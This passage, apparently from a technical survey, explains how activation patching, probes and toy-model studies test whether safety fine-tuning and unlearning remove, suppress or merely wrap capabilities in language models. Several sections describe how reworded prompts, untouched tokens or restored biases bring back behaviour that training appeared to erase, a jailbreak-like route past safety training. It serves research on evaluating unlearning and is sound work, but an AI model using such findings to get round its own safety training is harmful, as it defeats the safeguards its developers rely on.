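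$$\text{share restored} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{destination}}}{y_{\text{source}} - y_{\text{destination}}}.$$

Suppose a safety-trained model has $y = 5$ on the tulip request, which it answers, and $y = -3$ on the pathogen request, which it refuses. Copying one layer's activation from the tulip run into the pathogen run raises $y$ from −3 to 3, so the model now answers the pathogen request. This closes a share of $(3 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.75$ of the gap between the two runs.

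A late activation already contains the results of earlier computation, so this result doesn't show that the layer itself performs 75% of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognizes the combination. If we start from a run on random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head alone does not. If we start from the correct prompt, corrupting either one alone breaks the answer.

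Patching in only one direction can miss part of a mechanism. Copying activations from a working run into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the broken run into the working one tests whether they are necessary for it. If two components are redundant, restoring either one is enough to recover the behaviour, but corrupting only one changes nothing.

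The formula is undefined for the three toy models that ignore the topic, because source and destination give the same output and the denominator is zero. For these models, one has to report the change in logits instead. In the cancelled model, $y = 2s - 2r + b$, copying $r$ from the tulip run into the pathogen run raises $y$ by 2, copying the direct contribution $2s$ lowers it by 2, and copying both changes nothing. In the removed model, $y = b$, none of the three patches changes $y$.

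Detecting suppression takes one more step. The sum entering the ReLU is −3 for the tulip request and −1 for the pathogen request. The ReLU turns both into 0, so an ordinary patch has no effect. But if we add twice the difference of 2 to the tulip run, the sum becomes $-3 + 4 = 1$ and the output rises by 1. In the removed model, no topic signal leads to the output, so there is no difference to amplify.

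In a real network, the role of each path isn't known in advance. Ordinary patching gives the same result whether a component acts only through a second component or acts directly while the second boosts or cancels its signal. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, these cases can be distinguished with path patching, which limits a patch's effect to one chosen later component.

### Patching between the model before and after training

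One can also keep the prompt fixed and copy activations between two models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method, called cross-model activation patching, to compare how a base model and its fine-tuned versions track the things mentioned in a text. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) applies it one layer at a time to a base model and a preference-tuned version, and measures how far each swap shifts the gap in log probability between a preferred and a rejected response. The two models usually give different outputs on the same prompt, so the share restored is again defined, now as a share of the change that training made to the output.

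Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn this into a score for unlearning. They use three models: the full model, which learned the forget set; the reference model, which never saw it; and the unlearned model. They first copy the reference model's activations at layer $l$ into the full model, at the positions where it predicts the answer, and measure how far the log probability of the correct answer falls. Call this drop $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$. They then do the same with the unlearned model's activations to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. The layer's erasure ratio is

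$$\frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the unlearned model's activations hurt the answer as much as those of a model that never knew it, the ratio is 1. If the full model can still read the answer from them, the ratio is near 0. In one example, the drops at layer 9 were 0.039 and 0.346, a ratio of 0.11. The final score averages over layers, giving more weight to those with a larger $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ and leaving out those where it is negligible.

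Lee and colleagues tested whether the score could separate 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. Given a random model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a measure based on gradients with respect to the weights. The test used a one-billion-parameter model and invented authors from TOFU, so it's an open question how well the score works for hazardous knowledge. Because the score is capped at 1, excessive damage looks the same as perfect unlearning. A model's average can also hide large differences between prompts. One unlearned model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type.

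The result of a patch also depends on what the receiving model already knows. Lee and colleagues copy activations into a model that knows the answer, and it still computes with its own knowledge at the unpatched positions. The comparison with the reference model corrects for this. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by copying activations from a model that learned the TOFU facts into one that never did. The receiving model predicted 61% of the answer tokens alone and 100% with the copied activation. It could not have supplied the missing facts, so the activation must have contained them. A patch just before the output would succeed almost automatically, so the informative result is that the answer was usable from an intermediate layer onwards, and that this layer varied widely between inputs.

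A successful patch from an unlearned model shows that the information survived up to the patched layer, but not how training changed what happens to it afterward. Later layers might suppress the information or cancel its effect, or training might have deleted the connection that used to read it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the related point that copying activations identifies where information takes effect during a run, which may not be where the weights that produce it are located.

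Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, adds a test of whether a late change works without the early ones. Split each model at some layer. Let $U_B$ and $U_D$ be the early states of the base model and the trained model, and $L_B$ and $L_D$ their late layers. If $Y$ is the logit difference in favour of the trained model's preferred token, then

$$C = \big[Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)\big] - \big[Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)\big].$$

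Both brackets measure the effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the trained ones. The early layers are the trained ones in the first bracket and the base model's in the second. For example, if safety training built the detector $r$ in the early layers and made the late layers subtract it, the late change would favour refusal by 2 after the trained early layers and by 0 after the base model's, so $C = 2$. A new threshold in the late layers would have the same effect after either set of early layers, so $C$ would be 0. But a detector built entirely within the late layers would also give 0, so $C$ depends more on where the change is than on what kind of change it is.

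The effect of a fine-tuned model's late layers only sometimes depends on the changes to its early layers. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the late layers added 3.4 logits on maths prompts when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.3 when they followed its own. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers added 0.8 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 2.4 when they followed their own. Patching the late layers only within the instruction-tuned models would therefore have overestimated their effect without the early changes.

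### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a feature from a model's activations. If a probe can distinguish pathogen requests from tulip requests after unlearning, the activations still contain information about the topic, but the model may not use it. For example, the toy model with the dependence removed, $y = b$, could still compute $s$ perfectly for some other purpose, and a probe would detect it.

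Mazhar and Galhotra found with chest X-rays that probing can overstate or understate a classifier's dependence on a feature. In one experiment, the hospital an image came from had no effect on the classifier's prediction, but a probe could still identify the hospital from the classifier's activations (AUROC 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5). In another, the hospital did affect the prediction, through the style of its scanner. Applying LEACE, a method that makes a concept unreadable to any linear probe, reduced this effect from 0.219 in the untreated model to 0.015 but did not eliminate it.

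A failed probe can also be misleading because training may have stored the information in a different form. The logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate layer as if it were the last, has this weakness. For one unlearned TOFU answer, "historical fiction", Lee and colleagues got an erasure score of 0.80 with the logit lens and 0.21 with patching. The unembedding could no longer recover the answer directly from the middle layers, but the model's later layers could.

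To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers must change that information in the activations and observe the output. Natural starting points are the probe's direction and any features or circuits found by comparing the two models. Crosscoders, for example, are used to look for features the models share. But patching along a single direction introduces its own problems.

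### How patches mislead

McGrath and colleagues found that when a researcher ablates a component (sets its output to zero or to its average), other components may compensate for part of the lost effect. This can make the path from a dangerous topic to an answer look weaker than it is. To prevent such compensation, researchers can disable the suspected backups at the same time or hold later components at their normal values.

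Patching can also put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in real words of the same length, and for factual recall in GPT-2 XL the noise produced peak effects two to five times as high. In GPT-2 small, patching with noise made one attention head look harmful to a task it helps with, apparently because the noise had disrupted its normal behaviour. They therefore recommend using real words.

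Patching between models always creates a hybrid that nobody trained, even with real words. Zhou checked whether the results arose only because the two models use different internal coordinates. Rotating one model's activations to match the other's barely changed the average interaction (from 1.609 to 1.615 logits). This makes a simple mismatch an unlikely explanation, though the hybrids are still unnatural.

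The most confusing failures come from patching only part of an activation. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on prompts $A$ and $B$, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, then patching from $A$ into $B$ along $v$ gives

$$a_B + \big(v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B\big)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching an activation along a single direction can create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts $A$ and $B$, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second would change the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Let $a_A = (1, 0)$, $a_B = (0, 0)$, and let the output equal the second coordinate. Copying the whole activation from $A$ to $B$ gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output at 0. But if we patch only along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$,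 we get $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the output rises to 0.5 through a pathway that was dormant on both prompts.

Patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the output by −0.5, so the two halves look exactly like effects that cancel. A researcher who finds this pattern after safety training might conclude that a hidden dependence remains. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many components really contain cancelling pairs, and they regard at least some of the results as illusions. Wu and colleagues have disputed that interpretation. For safety, it matters whether the two halves can stop offsetting each other on a real prompt. This happens in the cancelled toy model whenever $r$ misses a rewording. In the two-coordinate example, the halves always offset each other on $A$ and $B$, so a researcher would need to find an input on which they don't before claiming cancellation.

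In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend comparing every such patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. On a movie-review task in a small Qwen model, patching a direction trained to change the answer moved the output three times as far as copying the entire final state. Across the models they tested, training the direction to match the network's own effect, rather than to produce a larger one, removed most of the excess. The size of a learned direction's effect is therefore poor evidence of how much the original network relied on that direction.

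A patch that has no effect is also weak evidence if the researcher chose the wrong place to patch. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a hypothesized set of directions from a fine-tuned model into its base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. From the first patch alone, the researchers might have concluded that the gain from fine-tuning didn't lie in that layer's activations.

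### Matching results to outcomes

No single test separates all five outcomes, but a combination of tests can. The table gives effects in logits for cases where the researcher can find the relevant activations. Retraining tests, which measure how quickly a lost ability returns, provide a separate kind of evidence because they change the weights.

| Outcome | Matched prompts, before and after training | More varied prompts | Patches inside the trained model | What could produce the same pattern |
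|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | The effect shrinks or grows but is not zero | The ratio stays about the same | Copying the topic's activation has a smaller or larger effect than in the original model | General damage that shrinks the effects of all features |
| Removal | The effect falls to zero, or to its level in the reference model | Still no effect | No patch of the topic's activations has an effect, separately, jointly or amplified | Patches in the wrong place, or backup components |
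| Suppression | The effect falls to zero | An effect appears when the feature is strong enough | An ordinary patch does nothing, but an amplified one has an effect | An amplified state that the model never produces |
| Cancellation | The effect falls to zero | An effect appears when a rewording triggers only one path | Patches of separate paths have opposite effects, and a joint patch has almost none | A direction that wakes a dormant pathway |
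| Addition | An effect appears where there was none | The effect appears wherever the new feature is present | Copying the new feature's activation has an effect only in the trained model | An old effect that was too small to detect, or a second feature that differs between the prompts |

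## Fine-tuning in small networks whose workings are known

Nobody can list all the features behind a large language model's answers, so it is hard to tell whether a test has missed one. Several groups have therefore studied small networks in which they planted the features themselves. The view that fine-tuning leaves old mechanisms in place comes mainly from these studies, but they also include clear exceptions.

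### Image classifiers with a planted cue

Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to standard sets of images. One set was CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. They drew a 3×3-pixel box on a chosen share of the images, in a position that depended on the class. A box is much easier to learn than the shape of a cat, so networks trained on these images came to rely on it.

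They then fine-tuned the networks on clean images without boxes. The table shows test accuracies in percent for ResNet-18, a common image network, when 60% of the original training images had a box and the fine-tuning set contained 2,500 clean images. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box instead of the photograph, and guessing gives about 10%.

| Training | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Box kept, photograph swapped |
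|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Training from scratch on the 2,500 clean images | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network classified about three quarters of the clean images correctly, so tests on clean images alone would have given no reason to suspect a problem. But accuracy fell to 24% or less when a box appeared in the wrong place, and when the box and the photograph indicated different classes, the network usually chose the class indicated by the box. The fine-tuning images had no boxes, so training did not penalize the network for still responding to boxes.

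The effect of fine-tuning depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. When 90% of the original images had a box, the network fine-tuned at the small rate still followed the box on 90.7% of the swapped photographs. The medium rate weakened this dependence, cutting the figure to 46.6%, but didn't remove it. In a longer experiment, a large rate made the network clearly invariant to the cue. However, when Lubana and colleagues used a large rate with only 2,500 images, accuracy on clean images was often poor, because such large updates destroy much of what the network learned before and amount to training from scratch.

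Reliance on the cue also changed, even at small rates, when the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training. Those networks had learned to ignore the photograph altogether, so they had to learn a new mechanism when the boxes disappeared.

### Linear connectivity

Lubana and colleagues wanted a way to detect such changes from the weights. Take two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that both do well on some data, and mix them:

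$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The networks are linearly connected if the loss of every mixture is no higher than the same mixture of the two original losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) \le (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_2).$$

If the loss rises above this line somewhere in between, there is a barrier. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes, so two copies of the same network could appear to have a barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues therefore first line up the neurons as well as they can.

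They conjecture that if a barrier remains after this, the two networks must rely on different features. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and their experiments with larger networks agree. Fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates usually left the network linearly connected to the original, and the two responded to the cue in the same way. Fine-tuning at a large learning rate produced a barrier, and the two networks responded to the cue differently.

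Linearly connected networks can rely on different features, and the conjecture does not rule this out. Suppose that in some data shape and background always agree with the correct label. One linear model outputs the shape score and another the background score. Their average is also right on every example, so the path between them has no barrier, but the two models will disagree on a plane photographed against a background typical of cats. Finding no barrier between a model and its fine-tuned version is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. A barrier is better evidence of a change, but matching neurons perfectly is computationally infeasible, and an imperfect match could itself create a barrier.

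### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If a barrier goes with different mechanisms, one could try to change a mechanism by creating a barrier on purpose. Connectivity-based fine-tuning does this with a loss of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\alpha\big|1 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{cue}}(\theta_\alpha)\big| \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \bar r_k^{\text{cue}} - \bar r_k^{\text{clean}}\big\rVert^2 .$$

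The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. In the second, $\theta_\alpha$ is a mixture of the new and original weights, usually near the halfway point. Training pushes the loss of this mixture on images with the cue towards 1, which builds the barrier. In the third, $\bar r_k$ is the average activation in the layer before the output for each of the $K$ classes, and training brings the averages for images with and without the cue closer together.

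On CIFAR-10 this worked well. As the table shows, the network's accuracy was about the same with no box, a correct box or a random one. When the photograph and the box disagreed, its predictions matched the box no more often than chance. It also did much better than a network trained from scratch on the same 2,500 clean images, so it had kept useful parts of its earlier training.

The treated network still depended on the cue in Lubana and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, although they describe the resulting representations as "completely invariant" to the cues. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and they coloured the box as well as positioning it. When 90% of the original images had such a box, the treated network classified 28.5% of images correctly without the cue and 72.9% with it. When the photograph was swapped, it followed the cue 46% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. After ordinary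 fine-tuning at the medium rate, the network followed the cue 57.9% of the time, so in this case the new method weakened the dependence only a little further.

The comparison also isn't quite even, because the new method trains on images with the cue and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. Some of the new method's advantage may come from those extra images. Removing the barrier term helps separate its effect from theirs, since the third term still uses them. On CIFAR-10 with 60% boxes, the network without the barrier term followed the box on 24.4% of swapped photographs, far fewer than after ordinary fine-tuning, so the extra images account for much of the improvement there. On CIFAR-100 with 60% boxes, the network followed the box on 81.6% of swapped photographs without the barrier term and 14.6% with it, so the barrier was essential there.

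Removing the third term instead produced the anti-correlation mentioned earlier. This happened on Dominoes, a dataset that joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing that serves as the cue. In one case accuracy was 71.3% without the cue, 22.2% with a random cue and 20.1% with the correct cue. Adding any picture seems to cause most of the drop, so the anti-correlation itself was probably slight.

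### Counting one letter after learning to count another

The claim that fine-tuning adds a wrapper comes from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which used two kinds of small transformer. They made the first kind by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights with a tool called Tracr, so they knew exactly how the model worked. For the second, they trained a model of about 3 million parameters on strings of the letters a, b and c generated by an artificial grammar. Each string began with tokens that stated a task, such as counting how often a occurs in the last 40 positions.

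In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model that could count the a's in a string and fine-tuned it to count the b's. In some runs, every string in the fine-tuning data contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could take a shortcut by counting the a's as before and adding 1. The researchers call the added step a wrapper, and they call the ability to count a's "weakly relevant" because relying on it gives the right answer on the fine-tuning data but not in general.

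The results depended heavily on how often the pretraining tasks involved counting b. When only 0.1% of the counting tasks did, a model fine-tuned with the shortcut at a small learning rate scored 99.9% on strings with the fixed difference and 0% on strings without it, so it had not learned to count b at all. Its accuracy at counting a on ordinary strings fell from 100% to 2.3%, so its outputs alone would suggest that it had lost this ability. When 30% of the counting tasks involved b and the shortcut worked on 80% of the fine-tuning strings, the model counted both letters almost perfectly after fine-tuning.

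### Pruning, probing and retraining

Jain and colleagues then looked for the old ability in the models that had learned the shortcut. They identified the neurons that most increased the loss on counting a and set them to zero. After fine-tuning at the small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough for the model to count a well again, and its performance on b fell. Deleting so few neurons is unlikely to have created a counting procedure, so the procedure must have been there already. In compiled models fine-tuned with the shortcut, setting a single weight to zero could raise accuracy on a by more than 60 percentage points.

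After fine-tuning, the model's answer still depended on a. The model needed the count of a to answer about b, and the wrapper changed how the model used that count. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning didn't delete the old procedure. But that procedure was useful for the fine-tuning task, and it might not survive training on a task that doesn't rely on it.

Linear probes gave similar results. At most layers of most fine-tuned models, a probe could recover the count of a about as well as in the original. Jain and colleagues tested the probes on strings without the fixed difference, so a probe could not get the count of a by subtracting 1 from the count of b. Probe accuracy dropped noticeably only when the ability was weakly relevant and they used the larger of their two learning rates.

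They also retrained the models on the original task and measured how long the ability took to return. The control was a model pretrained to count b and then trained to count a for the first time.

| Model | Steps until it counted a well |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned; pretraining had often asked for b | 100 to 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned; pretraining had rarely asked for b | about 3,000 |
| Control | about 4,500, and only at the larger learning rate |

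The gap in recovery speed between the fine-tuned models and the control is smallest for the models that matter most, those that had taken the shortcut and appeared to have lost the old ability. They needed about two thirds as many steps as the control. The real difference is larger, because a small learning rate was enough for the fine-tuned models but not for the control. Models that had often seen b in pretraining needed to change little when they learned to count it, so their quick recovery is expected. The pruning result therefore still best supports the claim that the procedure survived.

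Two further experiments more closely resemble safety training and unlearning. In one, Jain and colleagues trained a model to answer the old task wrongly by reporting the count of b whenever it was asked for the count of a. Retraining restored the correct answer about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning and faster than in the controls, and probes could still recover the count of a. This answers part of the worry above, because the training actively worked against the old answer.

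The other experiment imitated a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. During pretraining, three tokens could all mean "count", so the same request could be worded three ways. Fine-tuning on b used only one of these tokens. Afterwards the model could no longer count a when the prompt used that token, but if b had been common enough in pretraining, it still counted a perfectly when the prompt used either of the other two.

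### Where fine-tuning did change the mechanism

The original compiled models attend only to a, so their attention can show whether fine-tuning changed the computation. Jain and colleagues plotted how much attention each letter received after fine-tuning. With a small learning rate, or with the shortcut available, the models went on attending to a. With a larger rate and no shortcut, they attended to b as well. Very small updates could still recover the old ability in these models, but after fine-tuning at the largest rate tried, retraining at a small rate failed to bring it back.

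A second compiled program was harder to fine-tune. It sorted the letters of a string and returned the fifth largest, and fine-tuning trained it to return a letter of a different rank. At the smallest of the four learning rates, models kept the sorting step and changed only the step that reads off a letter, which is enough to solve the new task. The higher rates damaged the sorting step, which often led to poor performance. Yet at the highest rate, without a shortcut in the data, accuracy on the new task reached 99%, so presumably the model had found another way to do it.

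The claim that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" holds for low learning rates and tasks where an old ability is useful. This result is relevant because low rates are common in practice, but the same networks changed much more under stronger training.

### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues also trained models of 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to test something closer to real language. Each story comes with instructions that may ask for a feature such as a twist, a bad ending or foreshadowing. They then used three methods to fine-tune the models to stop writing twists. All three removed every story with a twist from the training data, and one did only that. Another also relabelled requests for foreshadowing as requests for a twist. The third also added requests for a twist to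 stories that had none, which teaches the model to ignore the request.

They then retrained each model on stories with twists and compared it with a control whose pretraining data had no twists. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier, 92% accurate on test stories, labeled whether each generated story had a twist. The ranges below cover two learning rates.

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
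|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 44–69% | 81–88% | 75–81% | 82–94% |
| Filtering, with foreshadowing relabelled | 31–50% | 81–88% | 50–62% | 75–81% |
| Filtering, with false requests for twists | 12% | 44–56% | 69–81% | 75–81% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Four of the six "deleted" models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before any retraining. They hadn't lost the ability, so they provide little evidence about whether a lost ability comes back. The fair comparison is between the control and the two models that had seen false requests, since all three started at 12%. (Part of that 12% may be classifier error.) After 300 steps of retraining, those two models wrote twists in 69% and 81% of their stories, and the control in 44%.

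All but one of the percentages in the original table are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories. With samples that small, the difference after 30 steps could easily be due to chance. The loss on stories with twists is a steadier measure, and it supports the same conclusion more strongly. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models reached a loss that the control never reached.

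Probes could also still detect from the models' activations whether a story had a twist, with only a small drop in accuracy at the lower learning rate and a somewhat larger one at the higher rate. Recognizing a twist is a different ability from writing one, but the probe result shows that the models kept information they would need to write twists. The retraining result is the evidence that they could quickly use it again.

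### A feature hidden behind a threshold

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used a network small enough to follow every contribution by hand. Its input is a list of 16 features, each present 10% of the time with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses the list to four numbers and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b).$$

The matrix $E$ is the encoder, and $U$ and the biases $b$ form the decoder. Because $h$ has only four numbers to represent 16 features, features have to share dimensions. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions in $h$. No linear edit of $h$ can therefore remove B's contribution and keep A's, but the decoder can suppress the output for B without changing the output for A.

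Samanta and colleagues trained the decoder to do this by penalizing any output for B, with the encoder held fixed. The effect resembles the suppressed toy model from earlier. Suppose B at strength 0.5 adds 0.5 to the sum that enters its ReLU, A at the same strength subtracts 0.5, and the bias is −1.5:

| Input | Sum entering the ReLU | Output | Output with the bias raised to 0 | Output if the ReLU is replaced by an absolute value |
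|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Neither | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A only | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The sum still has a different value for each of the three inputs, but the ReLU turns all three values into 0. Raising the bias makes the output respond to B again. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value also increases the output for B, but the output for A is even larger, so this change does not restore a detector for B.

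The 100 trained networks behaved in much the same way. Samanta and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that an input with B gets a higher output than one without it. After suppression, the AUROC was 0.505, almost the same as guessing. Restoring B's bias to its earlier value raised it to 0.815, while the absolute value gave 0.159, far worse than guessing. With a threshold that produced about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs with B. Recovering the old function fully also required restoring the decoder's weights for B.

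The training objective did not actually call for silence. For an input in which B has strength $t$, the terms of the loss that involve B's output $y$ are

$$\frac{(y-t)^2}{16} + y^2,$$

which is lowest at $y = t/17$. An output scaled down to one seventeenth would therefore have satisfied the objective and kept B exactly as detectable as before. In practice, training often pushed the sum below zero for almost every input. Once the sum is negative everywhere, the ReLU has a slope of zero, and B's own loss gives no signal to bring it back. So the objective favoured rescaling, but the search through possible weights ended in suppression.

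With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that doesn't turn every negative sum into zero, the result was much closer to rescaling. The typical size of B's output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851. Restoring the bias made the output larger but no better at detecting B, since nothing had been hidden. Many language models use such smooth functions in their MLPs, so the ReLU experiment, with its hard threshold, may be a poor guide to them.

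Recovery was also weaker in a version with a trainable intermediate layer, because that layer had changed too. AUROC was 0.787 before suppression, 0.509 after it and 0.538 with the bias restored.

### When the encoder can change

In the main experiment, the fixed encoder guarantees that B remains in $h$. When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder at the same rate as the decoder, B's contribution to $h$ shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then had no effect (AUROC 0.501), and the score of a linear probe on $h$ fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

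To find the cause, they started from suppressed networks and trained the encoder on different parts of the loss. Training on the loss from only the other 15 outputs, with none from B's output, shrank B's contribution to 0.0025. The same training with B absent from the inputs left it at exactly 0.2, and training on B's output alone left it at 0.176. The loss on the features that the network was supposed to keep therefore caused almost all of B's removal.

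B shares space with those features and disturbs their outputs. If $v$ is B's contribution to $h$, then under simplifying assumptions the loss on the other 15 outputs is

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathcal{L}(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{16}\, v^{\mathsf T} H v,$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B's strength and the matrix $H$ measures how strongly each direction in $h$ affects those outputs. The extra term is never negative, so training shrinks whatever part of $v$ the other outputs can feel. This holds when B is statistically independent of the other features. If B helped to predict them, the same training could have a reason to keep it.

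Even this suppression left a faint trace of B in $h$. A more flexible, nonlinear probe could still detect B with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise equal to 10% of the activations' original size lowered the AUROC to 0.502, about chance.

Samanta and colleagues recommend three checks for anyone who claims to have recovered a suppressed feature. The first is to test inputs without the feature, since a patch may simply raise every output. The second is to measure the size of the output separately from how well it detects the feature and how accurately it reflects the feature's strength. The third is to state which parts of the internal representation the training could change.

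The paper acknowledges that restoring the bias requires a saved copy of the earlier network, so the method is useful for studying suppression but is not an attack an outsider could mount. The authors also changed a bias in a small transformer, which raised the probability of a suppressed token from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's bias always raises its probability, so the increase is not evidence that the model had recovered anything. They do not claim that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

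### What carries over to large models

The main network in that study has 144 weights and biases, and the largest model in this section has 91 million. Large language models have billions, and their features are neither independent nor cleanly separable, so we can't infer from these experiments how often safety training leaves a dependence in place. The experiments do show that, whatever the size of the network, normal behaviour on the fine-tuning data is compatible with a mechanism that is almost unchanged, wrapped or nearly gone.

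These experiments also suggest what to look at in a large model. The learning rate mattered in all of the fine-tuning experiments. It also mattered whether the fine-tuning data contained the feature. Lubana and colleagues' clean images had no boxes, whereas safety fine-tuning uses many harmful requests and so trains the model to respond to them differently. The missing boxes are more like the wordings and languages that the safety data leave out. A model may go on responding to those as it did before, much as the counting model did with the tokens that fine-tuning hadn't used.

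For unlearning, the nearest parallel is training on the retain set. In Samanta and colleagues' network, this kind of training weakened the unwanted feature, but only because that feature was useless for everything else. Knowledge of how to grow a dangerous pathogen overlaps heavily with ordinary microbiology, so training on general biology might well preserve part of it. A retain set of unrelated text would put less pressure on the model to keep the knowledge, but would also rarely activate it. In the small network, the feature's contribution did not change at all when the feature never appeared in the inputs.

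## How safety fine-tuning changes the weights and the sensitivity to unsafe inputs

In 2024, Jain and colleagues trained a small network that, unlike those described so far, learned to refuse. They compared its weights before and after safety fine-tuning and repeated part of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Both Llama models are now old, but this is still the main study of what safety training does to the weights.

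### A small model that learns to refuse

Whether a request is harmful often depends on a combination of words. "Design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a bicycle" and "tell the history of bombs" are not. Jain and colleagues call the task ("design") the operator and the thing it applies to ("bomb") the operand. In their artificial version, the operand is a string of 15 to 25 symbols from an invented grammar, and an operator is a rule that replaces each symbol with another. Every prompt names two operators, which the model must apply in sequence.

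The safety training data contains ten operators. Two are safe with any string and two are unsafe with any string. The other six are safe with strings from one part of the grammar and unsafe with strings from another, so the model has to use both the operator and the string to classify a request. It learns to carry out safe requests and to answer unsafe ones with a "null" symbol, representing a refusal.

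The model has about 3 million parameters. Jain and colleagues trained it with supervised safety fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, each at a tenth and a hundredth of the peak pretraining learning rate. The table shows accuracies in percent.

| Method | Learning rate | Safe requests carried out | Unsafe requests refused | Unsafe requests, match with the forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | higher | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 |
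| Unlearning | lower | 99.7 | 99.9 | 31.2 |
| DPO | higher | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 |
| DPO | lower | 98.7 | 100.0 | 40.7 |
| Supervised | higher | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 |
| Supervised | lower | 99.7 | 100.0 | 72.8 |

The last two columns add up to more than 100%, so they can't describe the same outputs. Each score probably measures how often the model predicts the next symbol correctly when given the correct earlier ones, as in training. If so, the supervised models refused almost every unsafe request from the start, but more than half the time they could continue a forbidden answer that someone else had begun. Unlearning at the higher rate left much less of this ability, a difference the refusal rates don't show because they are similar for all six models.

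Two features of the task limit what it can show about removal. Eight of the ten operators remain necessary for safe requests, so the model could not delete them without failing on those requests. Nothing marked any combination as unsafe before safety training, so the model had to learn that distinction from scratch, whereas a large language model has been trained on a lot of text about bombs and may already represent a request as harmful.

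### The weight change in a small example

Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be a weight matrix before safety training and $W_{\text{new}}$ the same matrix afterwards. The weight change is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}.$$

Jain and colleagues mainly studied the first matrix in the MLP blocks of the last two layers. They report that the outputs of the weight change $\Delta W$ lie mostly in directions that the old matrix could not produce, and that $\Delta W$ acts mainly on unsafe inputs.

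Here is an invented example with both properties. An input has two numbers, the first for ordinary content and the second for harmfulness, and the matrix turns them into three:

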